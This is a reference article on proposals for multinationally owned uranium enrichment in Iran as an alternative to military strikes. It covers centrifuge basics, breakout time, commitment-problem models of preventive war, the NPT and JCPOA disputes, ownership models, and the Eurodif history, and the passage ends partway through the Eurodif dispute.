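# Multinational uranium enrichment proposals for Iran as an alternative to military strikes

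## Enrichment, breakout time and the reasons for striking first

Multinational enrichment proposals for Iran would have several states jointly own, finance or run its uranium enrichment. Enrichment makes fuel for nuclear reactors, but the same machines can also make the explosive for a nuclear bomb. Other governments have worried about Iran's enrichment since 2002, when an exiled opposition group disclosed that Iran was building a plant at Natanz. For two decades diplomats and scholars argued that a jointly owned plant could let Iran keep an enrichment industry while removing the reason to attack it, but nobody built one. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Some people now propose joint ownership for the most advanced AI projects too, in the hope that a state with a share in a dangerous technology will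 feel less need to destroy it.

### How a centrifuge plant works

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element) whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so plants separate them using the tiny difference in their weight. In the usual method, which the physicist John Holdren describes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge, a cylinder that spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Pipes carry the richer gas forward to the next centrifuge and the poorer gas back to the previous one. Because each centrifuge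 achieves so little, engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in chains called cascades.

Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to higher levels if operators feed the enriched gas into another cascade. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use, saw Iran do this at its underground plant at Fordow. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, describes 1,044 older centrifuges enriching uranium from 5% to 20%, and just 350 newer ones enriching it from 20% to 60%. Those 350 machines helped Fordow produce more than 34 kg of 60% enriched uranium a month.

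The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67%, which is enough for many power reactors; most use fuel enriched to 3–5%. The IAEA classifies uranium as "highly enriched" from 20%, and research reactors such as the one in Tehran run on fuel just below that level. Iran's highest declared level is 60%. Weapons grade is about 90%, and bomb designers are said to prefer 93%.

Uranium enriched to 5% is already most of the way to 90%, because most of the atoms that must be removed are gone. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235, and suppose for simplicity that the plant loses none of the 7. To reach 5%, the plant must remove 860 of the other atoms, which leaves 140 in all. Reaching 20% means removing another 105. The step from 20% to 60% removes about 23, and the step from 60% to 90% removes about four.

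The separative work unit (SWU) turns this into a measure of effort. Let a plant take in F kilograms of feed and put out P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, known as tails, and let x be the share of uranium-235 in each. The work in SWU is then

P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)).

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material gets purer in either direction. By conservation of mass, the feed needed per unit of product is F/P = (x_P − x_T)/(x_F − x_T).

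Holdren calculates the uranium and separative work units (SWU) needed for enrichment, assuming tails of 0.3%. Producing a kilogram of uranium at 5% takes 11.75 kg of natural uranium and 7.29 SWU, while a kilogram at 93% takes 232 kg and 202 SWU. But a state that already has uranium at 5% needs only 19.7 kg of it and another 58 SWU to produce a kilogram at 93%, because it did 71% of the work when it made the reactor fuel. The share of work already done is about 90% for uranium at 20%, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and 97% at 60%, according to Holdren. At 3.67%, the level the 2015 agreement allowed, the formula gives about 64%.

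Any shared plant large enough to fuel a power reactor could also enrich uranium for weapons. A large reactor uses about 146,000 SWU a year, while the uranium for an implosion bomb, the more efficient kind, takes about 5,000. A plant just big enough to keep one reactor running could therefore enrich the uranium for nearly thirty bombs a year. A consortium couldn't avoid this problem by building a smaller plant, because one too small to matter for weapons would be useless for electricity. Before June 2025 Iran had, by Holdren's estimate, a capacity of 60,000–100,000 SWU a year. That was more than enough for weapons but too little for its only power reactor, at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel anyway. Holdren infers that Iran had some mixture of motives, including a weapons option, a hedge against a Russian cut-off and a start on fuel for later reactors. We can't tell from the capacity alone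 which mattered most.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, once it decided to, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), it depends on the capacity of the state's enrichment plants, how much uranium it can feed them, and how enriched that uranium already is. The 2015 agreement aimed at a breakout time of at least a year. It let Iran enrich with about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges, each capable of 0.8–1 SWU a year. Together they could do 4,000–5,000 SWU in a year, about the amount needed to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium. The small stock of enriched uranium that Iran could keep would have reduced the work somewhat. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week".

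The stockpile accounts for most of that fall. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 17 May 2025, and its September report under the same title gives 440.9 kg for 13 June, the day the bombing began. *Iran has amassed even more near weapons-grade uranium, UN watchdog says* (Liechtenstein, 2025) reports that about 42 kg at that level is in theory enough for one bomb if enriched further. The figure comes from the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235, which is about 60% of 42 kg. By that measure, the June stock was enough for about ten bombs. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran could build as many as ten bombs but that this did not mean it had one, according to the Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025).

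Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the 25 kg is the approximate amount at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. It allows for losses in manufacture and is used to set how often inspectors must visit, but people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs. "Ten bombs" is therefore a rough figure, though other methods give similar results. Holdren assumes 20–25 kg of 93% uranium per weapon and gets 11–14 weapons from the same stock, for about 1,500 SWU altogether, or 110–140 SWU per weapon. Even at the low estimate of their capacity, Iran's plants could do about 160 SWU in a day.

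Nobody thought that Iran could do it in a day, since operators would have to rearrange and refill their cascades. Still, the comparison shows how little enrichment remained. Holdren adds that uranium enriched to 60% can explode without further enrichment. A 10–15 kiloton bomb made from it would need about four times as much uranium and would be too heavy for a missile.

Breakout time covers only the production of enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, not the building of the bomb itself. A US official told the Congressional Research Service in 2022 that Iran would need about a year for the remaining steps; General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, said "several months" in 2023. The estimate also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, which inspectors monitor, although US intelligence once thought a secret plant more likely. US officials said that even a full return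 to the 2015 limits would have left breakout time at less than a year, because Iran had since learned to run better centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* makes the same point about Iran's experience with 60% enrichment. Shipping uranium abroad and scrapping centrifuges would not remove this knowledge.

Since the bombing, nobody outside Iran can calculate the breakout time with any confidence, because the IAEA has not been able to check the stockpile. The agency does not even know the location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first strikes (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Under Holdren's modest assumption that Iran could get at a quarter of its old stockpile and 1% of its old centrifuges, it would need about four and a half months to enrich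 enough uranium for three bombs.

### Why a state might strike first

A pre-emptive attack forestalls an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack targets a capability that the rival does not yet have and might never use. The June 2025 campaign fits the second description, although governments like to call their own strikes pre-emptive, which sounds more like self-defence. As Murphy (2026) summarises in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a nuclear weapon, while the IAEA said that it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. American intelligence had also assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

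How to dissuade a government from striking first depends on whether it fears an imminent attack or a longer-term threat. Good evidence that Iran plans no attack this month ought to reassure a government considering pre-emption, but it does much less to reassure one worried about what Iran could do in five years, perhaps under other leaders.

Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. James Fearon described it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which tries to explain why states fight when they could avoid the destruction by agreeing beforehand to the terms the war would have produced. One of Fearon's explanations concerns a state whose rival is growing stronger. The rival may sincerely promise not to demand more later than it does now, but both sides know that nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. The state that is still ahead may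 therefore prefer to fight while it can win.

In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 1 unit a year, and each values next year's unit at nine tenths of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. The stronger state has an 80% chance of winning a war now and would lose 2 units from fighting, so attacking now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. If it waits a year, its chance of winning drops to 40%, and from then on its rival has to offer it only what war would bring, which is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, or 1.8 in today's terms. The rival can make waiting more attractive by giving up everything in dispute this year, but that adds only 1. Waiting is therefore worth 2.8 at best, so the stronger state attacks. In general, the declining state in Fearon's model attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's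 loss from fighting, and δ is the weight it gives to next year. In the example, the left side is 0.34 and the right side is 0.02, so the condition is met.

The stronger state fears the deal it will have to accept once its rival is strong, even if it does not fear an attack. Iran might never use a bomb, but having one could still let it back its allies or pressure its neighbours with much less risk of punishment.

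Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several such cases to one cause, a shift in power that is both large and fast. Speed matters because concessions take time. If the stronger state's chance of winning fell only from 80% to 78%, its rival could make up the loss by giving up part of the first year's stake, and could do the same after each further small drop. Breakout time is in effect an estimate of how suddenly the shift could come. Israel or the United States could wait if they expected a year's warning, because they would still have time to act, but a week's warning might not be enough.

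The simple model fits Iran imperfectly for two reasons. First, it assumes that a war settles the matter for good, but the June 2025 strikes did not, since the same two countries attacked again eight months later. If bombing only delays the problem, it is worth less than 6 in the example above, perhaps much less. Second, Iran has a commitment problem of its own. Giving up enrichment would make it weaker, and it would then have no sure way to hold the other side to its promises. The United States left the 2015 agreement while inspectors were still verifying that Iran was complying.

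### The quarrel over Article IV

Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970. The treaty bars it from making or acquiring nuclear weapons (Article II) and requires it to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to reveal any diversion of nuclear material (Article III). Article IV, which does not mention enrichment, affirms that every party has an "inalienable right" to produce and use nuclear energy peacefully. The right applies "without discrimination", but only to states that respect the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons.

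Iran reads the NPT's right to peaceful nuclear energy as covering enrichment at any level. In a statement that the IAEA circulated in 2025, Iran argued that the treaty does not prohibit enrichment to 60% and that the agency was monitoring its 60% uranium. Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna said neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument sets a 3% ceiling. The text of the NPT does not set a limit on enrichment. Iran can also point to the treaty's words "without discrimination", since Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium and have no nuclear weapons.

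The United States replies that a right to nuclear energy is not a right to every technology behind it. A state can buy its fuel, as Iran does for Bushehr. The right also comes with conditions, and Iran has a poor record of meeting them. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) found that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places, which the agency linked to a secret, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. In resolutions from 2006 onwards, the Security Council had also ordered Iran to suspend its sensitive nuclear work. Those orders lapsed in 2016 and came back into force in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), although China, Russia and Iran deny that their return was valid.

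The Security Council's orders are the strongest part of this reply, because they bind Iran whatever Article IV means. The claim that the treaty contains no right to enrich is weaker, and the United States has not always acted on it, since it accepted Iranian enrichment in the 2015 agreement. Israel never joined the NPT and has less interest in how it is interpreted. Its governments have mostly demanded zero enrichment, meaning none on Iranian soil, because they argue that any working plant keeps the option of a bomb open. Establishing that Iran has a legal right to enrich would not answer that objection, because the right would not lengthen breakout time.

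### The 2015 agreement and what followed

Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015. It limited Iran's enrichment without settling whether Iran had a right to enrich. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level. It also accepted limits on its centrifuges and wider inspections, and in return the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted sanctions. The main limits on enrichment were to begin expiring in January 2026, and critics objected to this from the start. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. From July 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another, arguing that the remaining parties had failed to preserve the benefits it was due. It ended the extra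 inspections in February 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April. France, Germany and the United Kingdom ended what remained of the agreement in August 2025, two months after the bombing, by triggering its "snapback" clause, which restored the UN sanctions a month later.

Talks and attacks have overlapped since then. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026, with Grossi attending, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The war began two days later. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) describes fighting that continued at a lower level into October despite a ceasefire in April. The two governments signed a memorandum in June and then missed a deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's nuclear industry never stopped* (2026).

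| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | The Shah's government invests in Eurodif, a multinational enrichment venture in France; Iran concludes its safeguards agreement with the IAEA |
| August 2002 | An exiled opposition group discloses the Natanz enrichment plant |
| Late 2003 | Iran halts its organised weapons programme, according to US intelligence |
| 2005–2006 | Russia offers joint enrichment on Russian soil; the Security Council orders Iran to suspend enrichment |
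| February 2010 | Iran begins enriching to 20% |
| 14 July 2015 | Iran and six powers conclude the JCPOA, which takes effect on 16 January 2016 |
| 8 May 2018 | The United States leaves the JCPOA |
| April 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 60% |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel, and then the United States, bombs Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| 27 September 2025 | UN sanctions on Iran return |
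| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran again; a ceasefire follows on 8 April |
| 18 June 2026 | Washington and Tehran sign a memorandum that allows 60 days for a nuclear deal; the deadline passes on 17 August without one |
| December 2026 | Iran rejects any ceiling on enrichment and still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites |

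## How shared ownership is meant to change an attacker's calculation

### ElBaradei's proposal and the 2005 expert group

Governments had studied shared fuel plants since the 1970s, but the current debate starts with Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA. In *Towards a Safer World*, published in The Economist in October 2003, he argued that the NPT left too small a margin of safety. A country could legally build enrichment plants and then abandon its promises, and most experts thought it could have a weapon "within a matter of months". ElBaradei wanted countries to agree that civilian enrichment, and the extraction of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, would take place only in plants under multinational control. In return, legitimate users would be assured of fuel. The nuclear-armed states would take part too, and no later government would be free to withdraw.

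In June 2004 ElBaradei appointed 26 experts to work out the options. They served in a personal capacity and included the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, a former Iranian ambassador and a US State Department official. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (February 2005), is often known by its document number, INFCIRC/640.

The group judged every scheme by two goals. Assurance of supply means that a customer can count on getting its fuel whatever its political relations with the supplier. Assurance of non-proliferation means that everyone else can be confident the plant won't help anyone build a bomb. Arrangements that serve one goal often damage the other. For example, if the partners learn nothing about the technology, it won't spread, but they have to trust whoever knows it.

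The options ranged from ordinary contracts to full joint ownership. Suppliers could promise to keep capacity available for a country that gave up building its own plant, possibly backed by a group of governments or the IAEA. The more ambitious options were to turn an existing national plant into a multinational one or to have several countries build a new plant together. The group listed the advantages and drawbacks of each option compared with a national plant under ordinary safeguards, but it did not rank the options.

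The group thought the market already largely assured countries of a fuel supply. In two years one Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies, and the group expected world enrichment capacity to exceed demand for another decade. It accepted that some countries might not find this reassuring. Still, a new shared plant was hard to justify on fuel supply alone, so the case for one had to rest mostly on non-proliferation.

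The group also retreated from ElBaradei's universal rule and recommended voluntary arrangements instead. It thought that a binding rule would change the bargain in Article IV of the NPT, and that states without nuclear weapons would probably accept one only if it applied to every state. ElBaradei put the options to the 2005 NPT conference and, as Dawn's *UN nuclear chief pushes sea change* reports, also proposed a five-year moratorium on new fuel plants anywhere. Without a general rule, Iran faced a request that Japan and Brazil did not.

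Thomson and Forden, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, soon applied the joint-plant option to Iran. *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (2006) proposed a plant on Iranian soil that Iran and Western governments would own and run together. Iran would promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else.

### What ownership consists of

Discussions of "ownership" conflate four questions: who holds the shares, where the plant stands, who knows the technology, and who controls the enriched uranium. The IAEA group already treated siting, access to technology and the partners' involvement as separate choices. It distinguished four degrees of access, from full knowledge to none, and five degrees of involvement, from buying fuel to joint research and construction. Control of the enriched uranium should also be considered separately because Iran's stockpile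 greatly shortened its breakout time.

Ownership of an enrichment plant, its location and the knowledge of how to run it can be split between countries. Several countries held shares in Eurodif, but its enrichment plant was in France and the knowledge of how it worked was French. Responsible Statecraft's *What exactly is 'shared uranium enrichment' anyway?* describes a Princeton proposal in which Iran would supply the machines, the operators and therefore the knowledge for a plant on a partner's territory.

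Iran is offering to share ownership of its enrichment while keeping the site and its existing stock of uranium. The physicist Frank von Hippel and the former Iranian nuclear negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian have long advocated a consortium. In *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026), they write that Iran is willing to put its enrichment under multinational control but not to move it to a neutral country. Iran's security chief has also repeated that Iran will not send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

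Shared ownership by itself should matter least to a potential attacker, because it doesn't change breakout time. A partner's share matters for what comes with it, such as the partner's engineers in the plant, a vote on what the plant does, or money the partner would hate to lose.

A week before the bombing of June 2025, the former US envoy Richard Nephew and the analyst Patrick Clawson sorted the many proposals for Iran into three models. As Nephew and Clawson (2025), in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, describe them:

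- **Financial stake.** Iran pays for part of a company and receives enriched uranium, but has no enrichment plant at home and perhaps no access to the technology.
- **Divided technical steps.** Each partner does part of the work of making fuel. Iran might import ore, convert it to uranium hexafluoride and send the gas abroad for the remaining steps.
- **Black-box operation.** The plant can stand in Iran, but Iranians have no part in the technology. The European company Urenco runs a plant in the United States on these terms.

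A financial stake would put the centrifuges out of Iran's reach, and so would dividing the production steps among countries if Iran's part stopped at conversion. Both arrangements appeal to a potential attacker for that reason, and Iran resists them for the same reason. A black box would keep the plant in Iran, but Iran already knows most of the technology it would hide. Iran got centrifuge designs from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who had stolen them from Urenco, and it has since developed better machines. A black box could only keep Iran from learning about more advanced foreign centrifuges.

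The IAEA group thought Eurodif was the better model when most partners lacked enrichment know-how, and Urenco was better when they already had it. Iran has that know-how, so by this test it belongs in something like Urenco, with a plant of its own, which its adversaries want to avoid.

### The attacker's comparison

Supporters give two reasons why a shared plant would be safer from attack. According to The Week's *Iran proposes regional nuclear consortium with Saudi Arabia, UAE* (2025), Iranian officials said that partners could provide checks beyond those of international inspectors. The officials also wanted to tie the programme's fate to the interests of Iran's Arab neighbours. Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal*, written just after the June 2025 war, puts this second reason more bluntly, as "a buffer against unilateral attack". Better oversight makes the plant less dangerous,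 while giving neighbours something to lose only makes it harder to bomb.

A simple comparison, which is this reference's own illustration and not a model from the literature, keeps these effects apart. A state attacks when

t × s × H > C − D

where

- t is the chance that the host turns to weapons, by takeover or by secretly diverting material or know-how;
- s is the chance that it succeeds before anyone can respond;
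- H is the harm if it does;
- C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation and quarrels with other governments;
- D is the value of the delay that an attack buys.

The left side is the expected loss from waiting. To avoid counting the same benefit twice, suppose that t covers the next few years and that an attack would prevent a bomb in that time. D is then whatever the attacker gains from delay beyond those years, perhaps because the host's government may have changed by then. D can also be negative, since a country that has been attacked may decide it needs a bomb after all.

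Assurance of supply may persuade Iran to accept a deal, but it is not part of this comparison. Even perfectly reliable fuel might not change an attacker's reasoning.

It matters a great deal which country hosts enrichment. Mintz and Sharp point out in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (2026) that the Trump administration has used force to prevent enrichment in Iran while tolerating its spread elsewhere, notably to South Korea and perhaps Saudi Arabia. Since the technology is the same, Washington must expect these hosts to behave differently, fear the result less, or rule out attacking a friendly country.

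**Foreign staff** mainly lower s, because they can report diversion. Thomson and Forden wanted Western technicians in the plant at all hours, Western accountants watching its business, and Western managers involved in every operating decision. A host that expects diversion to be discovered quickly also has less reason to try it, which lowers t. The IAEA group agreed that a mixed team makes diversion less likely, provided its members do not collude.

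But engineers can watch only the plant they work in. The group warned that a declared plant can help hide a secret one, because it provides a cover for suspicious purchases, trains the necessary people and obscures traces of enriched uranium. The secret plant could be small, because enough centrifuges to produce the material for one bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room. A consortium might therefore make the shared plant safer but a hidden one easier to build, and an attacker would have to consider both effects.

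An alarm is also useful only if there is time to act on it. The physicist Rob Goldston, in *One Big Beautiful Iran Nuclear Deal*, argues that Israel and the United States have shown they can stop a breakout in less than the year the Obama administration assumed was necessary, but that they need to know promptly when one begins. The IAEA group hoped for a warning within the three months it thought necessary "to do something about it". Yet von Hippel and Mousavian calculate that Iran, starting from its stock of 60% uranium, could make one bomb's worth every 25 days with a single cascade of 175 advanced centrifuges. Even if foreign staff reported a takeover on the first day, that would leave less than a month to respond before Iran had enough for a bomb.

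Keeping the enriched uranium abroad lowers s because a host with no stock of it would have to start from natural uranium to reach weapons grade. By Holdren's figures, that takes about three and a half times as much work as starting from material at 5%, so it would take proportionally longer with the same machines.

**Partners who can withdraw parts and expertise** also lower s, though probably not by much in the short run. Urenco designs its plants in Britain, makes its centrifuges in the Netherlands and does its research in Germany, so a member that left would struggle to build new capacity. Its existing plant could keep running, as the IAEA group noted. Withdrawal would therefore do much more damage to a country's plans for a twenty-year enrichment industry than to an attempt to build a bomb within months. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so it would have even less to fear unless the shared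 plant used foreign machines. Foreign machines would probably be better than Iran's, however, and so would enrich uranium for a bomb faster until they broke down.

**Partners whom a strike would hurt** raise C but do not directly change t or s. They could even encourage a takeover, because a host that feels safe from bombing has less to fear from one. Nephew and Clawson add that in a breakout Iran could take foreign inspectors hostage, even American ones, and use them as human shields. This would make it harder for governments to respond, even though the inspectors were meant to give them time to do so.

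### An owner and an excluded state

Suppose a state worries about a neighbour's national enrichment plant. In this invented example, it puts the chance that the neighbour will turn to weapons at 20%, the chance that the neighbour would then succeed before anyone could respond at 50%, and the resulting harm at 1,000 units. Multiplying these gives an expected loss from waiting of 100 units. Attacking would bring a loss of 90 units, less 30 for the value of delaying the neighbour, so the threshold for an attack is 60. The state attacks because the expected loss from waiting is above that threshold.

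The table compares a neighbour that becomes a part-owner of the plant with an excluded state, which fears the plant and can attack it but has no share in it.

| | National plant | Shared plant, seen by an owner | Shared plant, seen by an excluded state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover or diversion (t) | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of success before a response (s) | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Harm (H) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
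| Expected loss from waiting | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| Cost of attacking (C) | 90 | 150 | 100 |
| Value of delay (D) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Threshold (C − D) | 60 | 120 | 70 |
| Decision | Attack | Wait | Attack |

The co-owner has its own people in the plant and trusts their reports, so its expected loss falls to 30. Bombing would also kill those people and destroy the co-owner's investment, which raises its threshold for bombing to 120. Either change alone would have been enough to deter it.

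A state excluded from the consortium has no staff inside the plant. It accepts that the partners might notice a takeover, but sees no reason to think the host's intentions have changed. It attacks the plant, which an owner was content to leave alone, because it would lose no property and would only have to deal with the partners' anger.

The owner and the excluded state differ mostly in their estimates of t and s. If the excluded state accepted the owner's estimates, its expected loss would also be 30 and it would wait. But a state that thinks its survival is at stake may put the harm far above 1,000, and if it put the harm above about 2,300, it would attack even using the owner's estimates.

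Israel is the obvious excluded state in Iran's case. Responsible Statecraft recommends a consortium with the Gulf states but predicts that it would cause a "guaranteed diplomatic crisis" with Israel. The IAEA group saw nothing to stop a state outside the NPT, such as Israel, from joining a voluntary venture, though its NPT partners would have to change their policies. An Israeli and an Iranian served together in that group, but an enrichment plant jointly owned by their countries is hard to imagine.

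It seems more plausible that a partner Israel trusts, most obviously the United States, would put staff in the plant and tell Israel what they learned. This would reassure Israel only as far as it trusted American judgement about Iran. The presence of American engineers would also make Israel less willing to attack, since killing them would damage Israel more than killing engineers from a country it depends on less.

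### The takeover objection

Nephew and Clawson would leave out most of these adjustments. They advised Washington to judge the number and quality of any centrifuges in Iran on the assumption that Iran could later seize and use them, whatever the contracts said and whoever ran them at first. They said consortium arrangements should not affect the assessment "at all". On this view, t and s in the comparison above would be the same as for a national plant of the same size. They would fall only if Iran were left with fewer centrifuges, worse ones or less uranium.

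The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also warns that if Iran joined and supplied a regional consortium, it would presumably keep centrifuges, the equipment for making them and possibly working plants (FDD, 2025).

Shared ownership cannot physically prevent a host government from seizing an enrichment plant, as an IAEA group acknowledged in 2005. The host could create a political emergency, expel the foreign partners, leave the NPT and run the plant alone, just as it could with a national plant. The group argued that having partners would make this harder to hide and give the host more to lose. A takeover would alienate the partners, might bring retaliation and would alert other countries. To strengthen the deterrent, a host could give up its right to leave the NPT, accept continued safeguards or agree to return what it had received. A government ready to seize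 a plant would presumably break those promises too, but doing so would remove any doubt about its intentions.

Nephew and Clawson's rule bases a risk assessment on what Iran could do, without considering how likely Iran is to do it or how soon anyone would know. Taken literally, the rule would also make IAEA inspectors worthless, since a host can expel inspectors as easily as engineers. Yet Nephew and Clawson call the inspectors' role essential and warn against using a consortium as an excuse to relax it. That warning is fair, because the IAEA group had suggested that multinational staffing might allow the agency to do less checking. But if early warning from inspectors is valuable, early warning from partners has some value too.

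Partners might also notice things that inspectors would miss. Enrichment companies guard their centrifuge designs, and inspectorates prefer to keep their staff away from knowledge that could help someone build a bomb. Inspectors therefore rely partly on indirect signs, such as the enrichment level in the pipes and trace particles around the plant. The partners' engineers, who run the machines, and their managers, who approve the purchases, would know much more than inspectors about what was normal.

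Shared ownership does not slow down the centrifuges. If the host has thousands of machines and a stockpile of 60% enriched uranium, learning of a takeover a few days earlier will not help much, and Nephew and Clawson's rule is close to right. Early warning is more useful if the plant is small and sends its product abroad as it makes it, because the host would need months to produce enough for a bomb and the partners' governments could use that time to respond. The rule works best for deciding how large a plant to allow, by assuming that the host will seize it and asking whether anyone could stop the host before it had enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

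## A plant abroad with Iran as a shareholder

Under the financial-stake model, Iran would own part of an enrichment plant in another country. It would have a seat on the board and receive some of the output as reactor fuel, but it would have no centrifuges at home. France built such a plant in the 1970s with the Shah's money, and in 2005 Russia offered Iran a share in another.

Iran could not seize a plant in France or Siberia. Its engineers also would not get practice operating the plant, which is the main way crews get better at the difficult job of keeping thousands of centrifuges running together. Iran would not build up a stock of enriched gas, and the plant would add no targets in Iran to those Iran had built on its own.

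Iran might still build a secret enrichment plant, though it would have no declared plant to provide cover. Its shares in the plant abroad would not help anyone find a hidden one, and Iran could use the fuel it received as feed. A large reactor uses about 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5% each year. On Holdren's figures, a secret plant could turn that into about a tonne of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 40 to 50 bombs, with most of the enrichment already done.

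A careful consortium would deliver finished fuel. To enrich the uranium further, Iran would have to turn the ceramic pellets back into gas, and inspectors who count fuel assemblies would notice if some went missing. The fuel that Russia sells for the Bushehr reactor carries the same risk of diversion, so this is not an objection to a shareholding in particular.

Iran objects to depending on the host country. A shareholder whose plant, uranium and money are all in another country has to trust that country's government and courts. Iranian officials cite Eurodif as their reason for refusing to do so again.

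### Eurodif

France set up Eurodif in 1973 so that European power companies would not have to rely on American and Russian enrichment. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands joined the first talks but left to develop centrifuges as Urenco, according to Genton's *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1980), a French Senate report on the company. Eurodif used an older method, gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers. Sweden also withdrew and sold its 10% share to Iran in 1974, according to Nephew and Clawson. Iran's own history of its programme, which the IAEA published, dates the purchase to 1975.

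Iran's atomic energy organisation owned 40% of a Franco-Iranian company called Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, giving Iran an indirect stake of 10%. The French state company Cogema owned the rest of Sofidif and, with its direct holding, controlled 51.53% of Eurodif. Each shareholder could take output in proportion to its shares. By Genton's figures, the finished plant would provide 10.8 million SWU a year, enough for about a hundred reactors of the size France was then building, so Iran's share would have supplied about ten.

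The Shah also provided much of the money. In 1974 Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, and in 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. Nephew and Clawson describe the $180 million as also being a loan.

The partners argued hard over where to build. Genton admits that the Belgian and Italian sites were as good as the French one or better on economic and technical grounds, and that Italy offered larger tax breaks. France prevailed because it owned the enrichment process. Genton lists as one advantage that a French site spared France the political risk of having a crucial part of its fuel supply abroad. Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran had to accept that risk. Iran later used the same reasoning to argue for enriching at home.

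After the revolution of February 1979 the new government lost interest in nuclear power. It cancelled two French reactors in April, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*, and work on two German ones at Bushehr had already stopped. In June Iran told Eurodif's board that it would not honour its purchase contracts, and it stopped paying what it owed as a shareholder. Eurodif asked the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris to arbitrate, and in October had a court freeze the $1 billion that the French Atomic Energy Commission owed Iran. Eurodif estimated that Iran's default would cost it more than 9 billion francs, then about $2 billion, over the 1980s.

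A partner that needed less fuel could sometimes negotiate a smaller commitment. Italy's nuclear programme had also fallen behind, and the other shareholders let it cut its holding from 25% to 16.25%. Iran's new government sent contradictory signals about whether it wanted to remain a shareholder.

The dispute lasted twelve years. Iran wanted its loan back with interest, while Eurodif and other French companies wanted compensation for the contracts Iran had cancelled. French judges had to decide whether companies could seize money due to a foreign state. That question was still before France's highest civil court in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). Meanwhile, the two governments had reached a partial agreement under which France would repay $330 million and the rest would go to arbitration. Iran's parliament ratified it on 17 May 1987, according to MEES's *Financial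 and Banking News* (1987). Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) had reported on 23 November that Iran's official news agency had announced the French payment.

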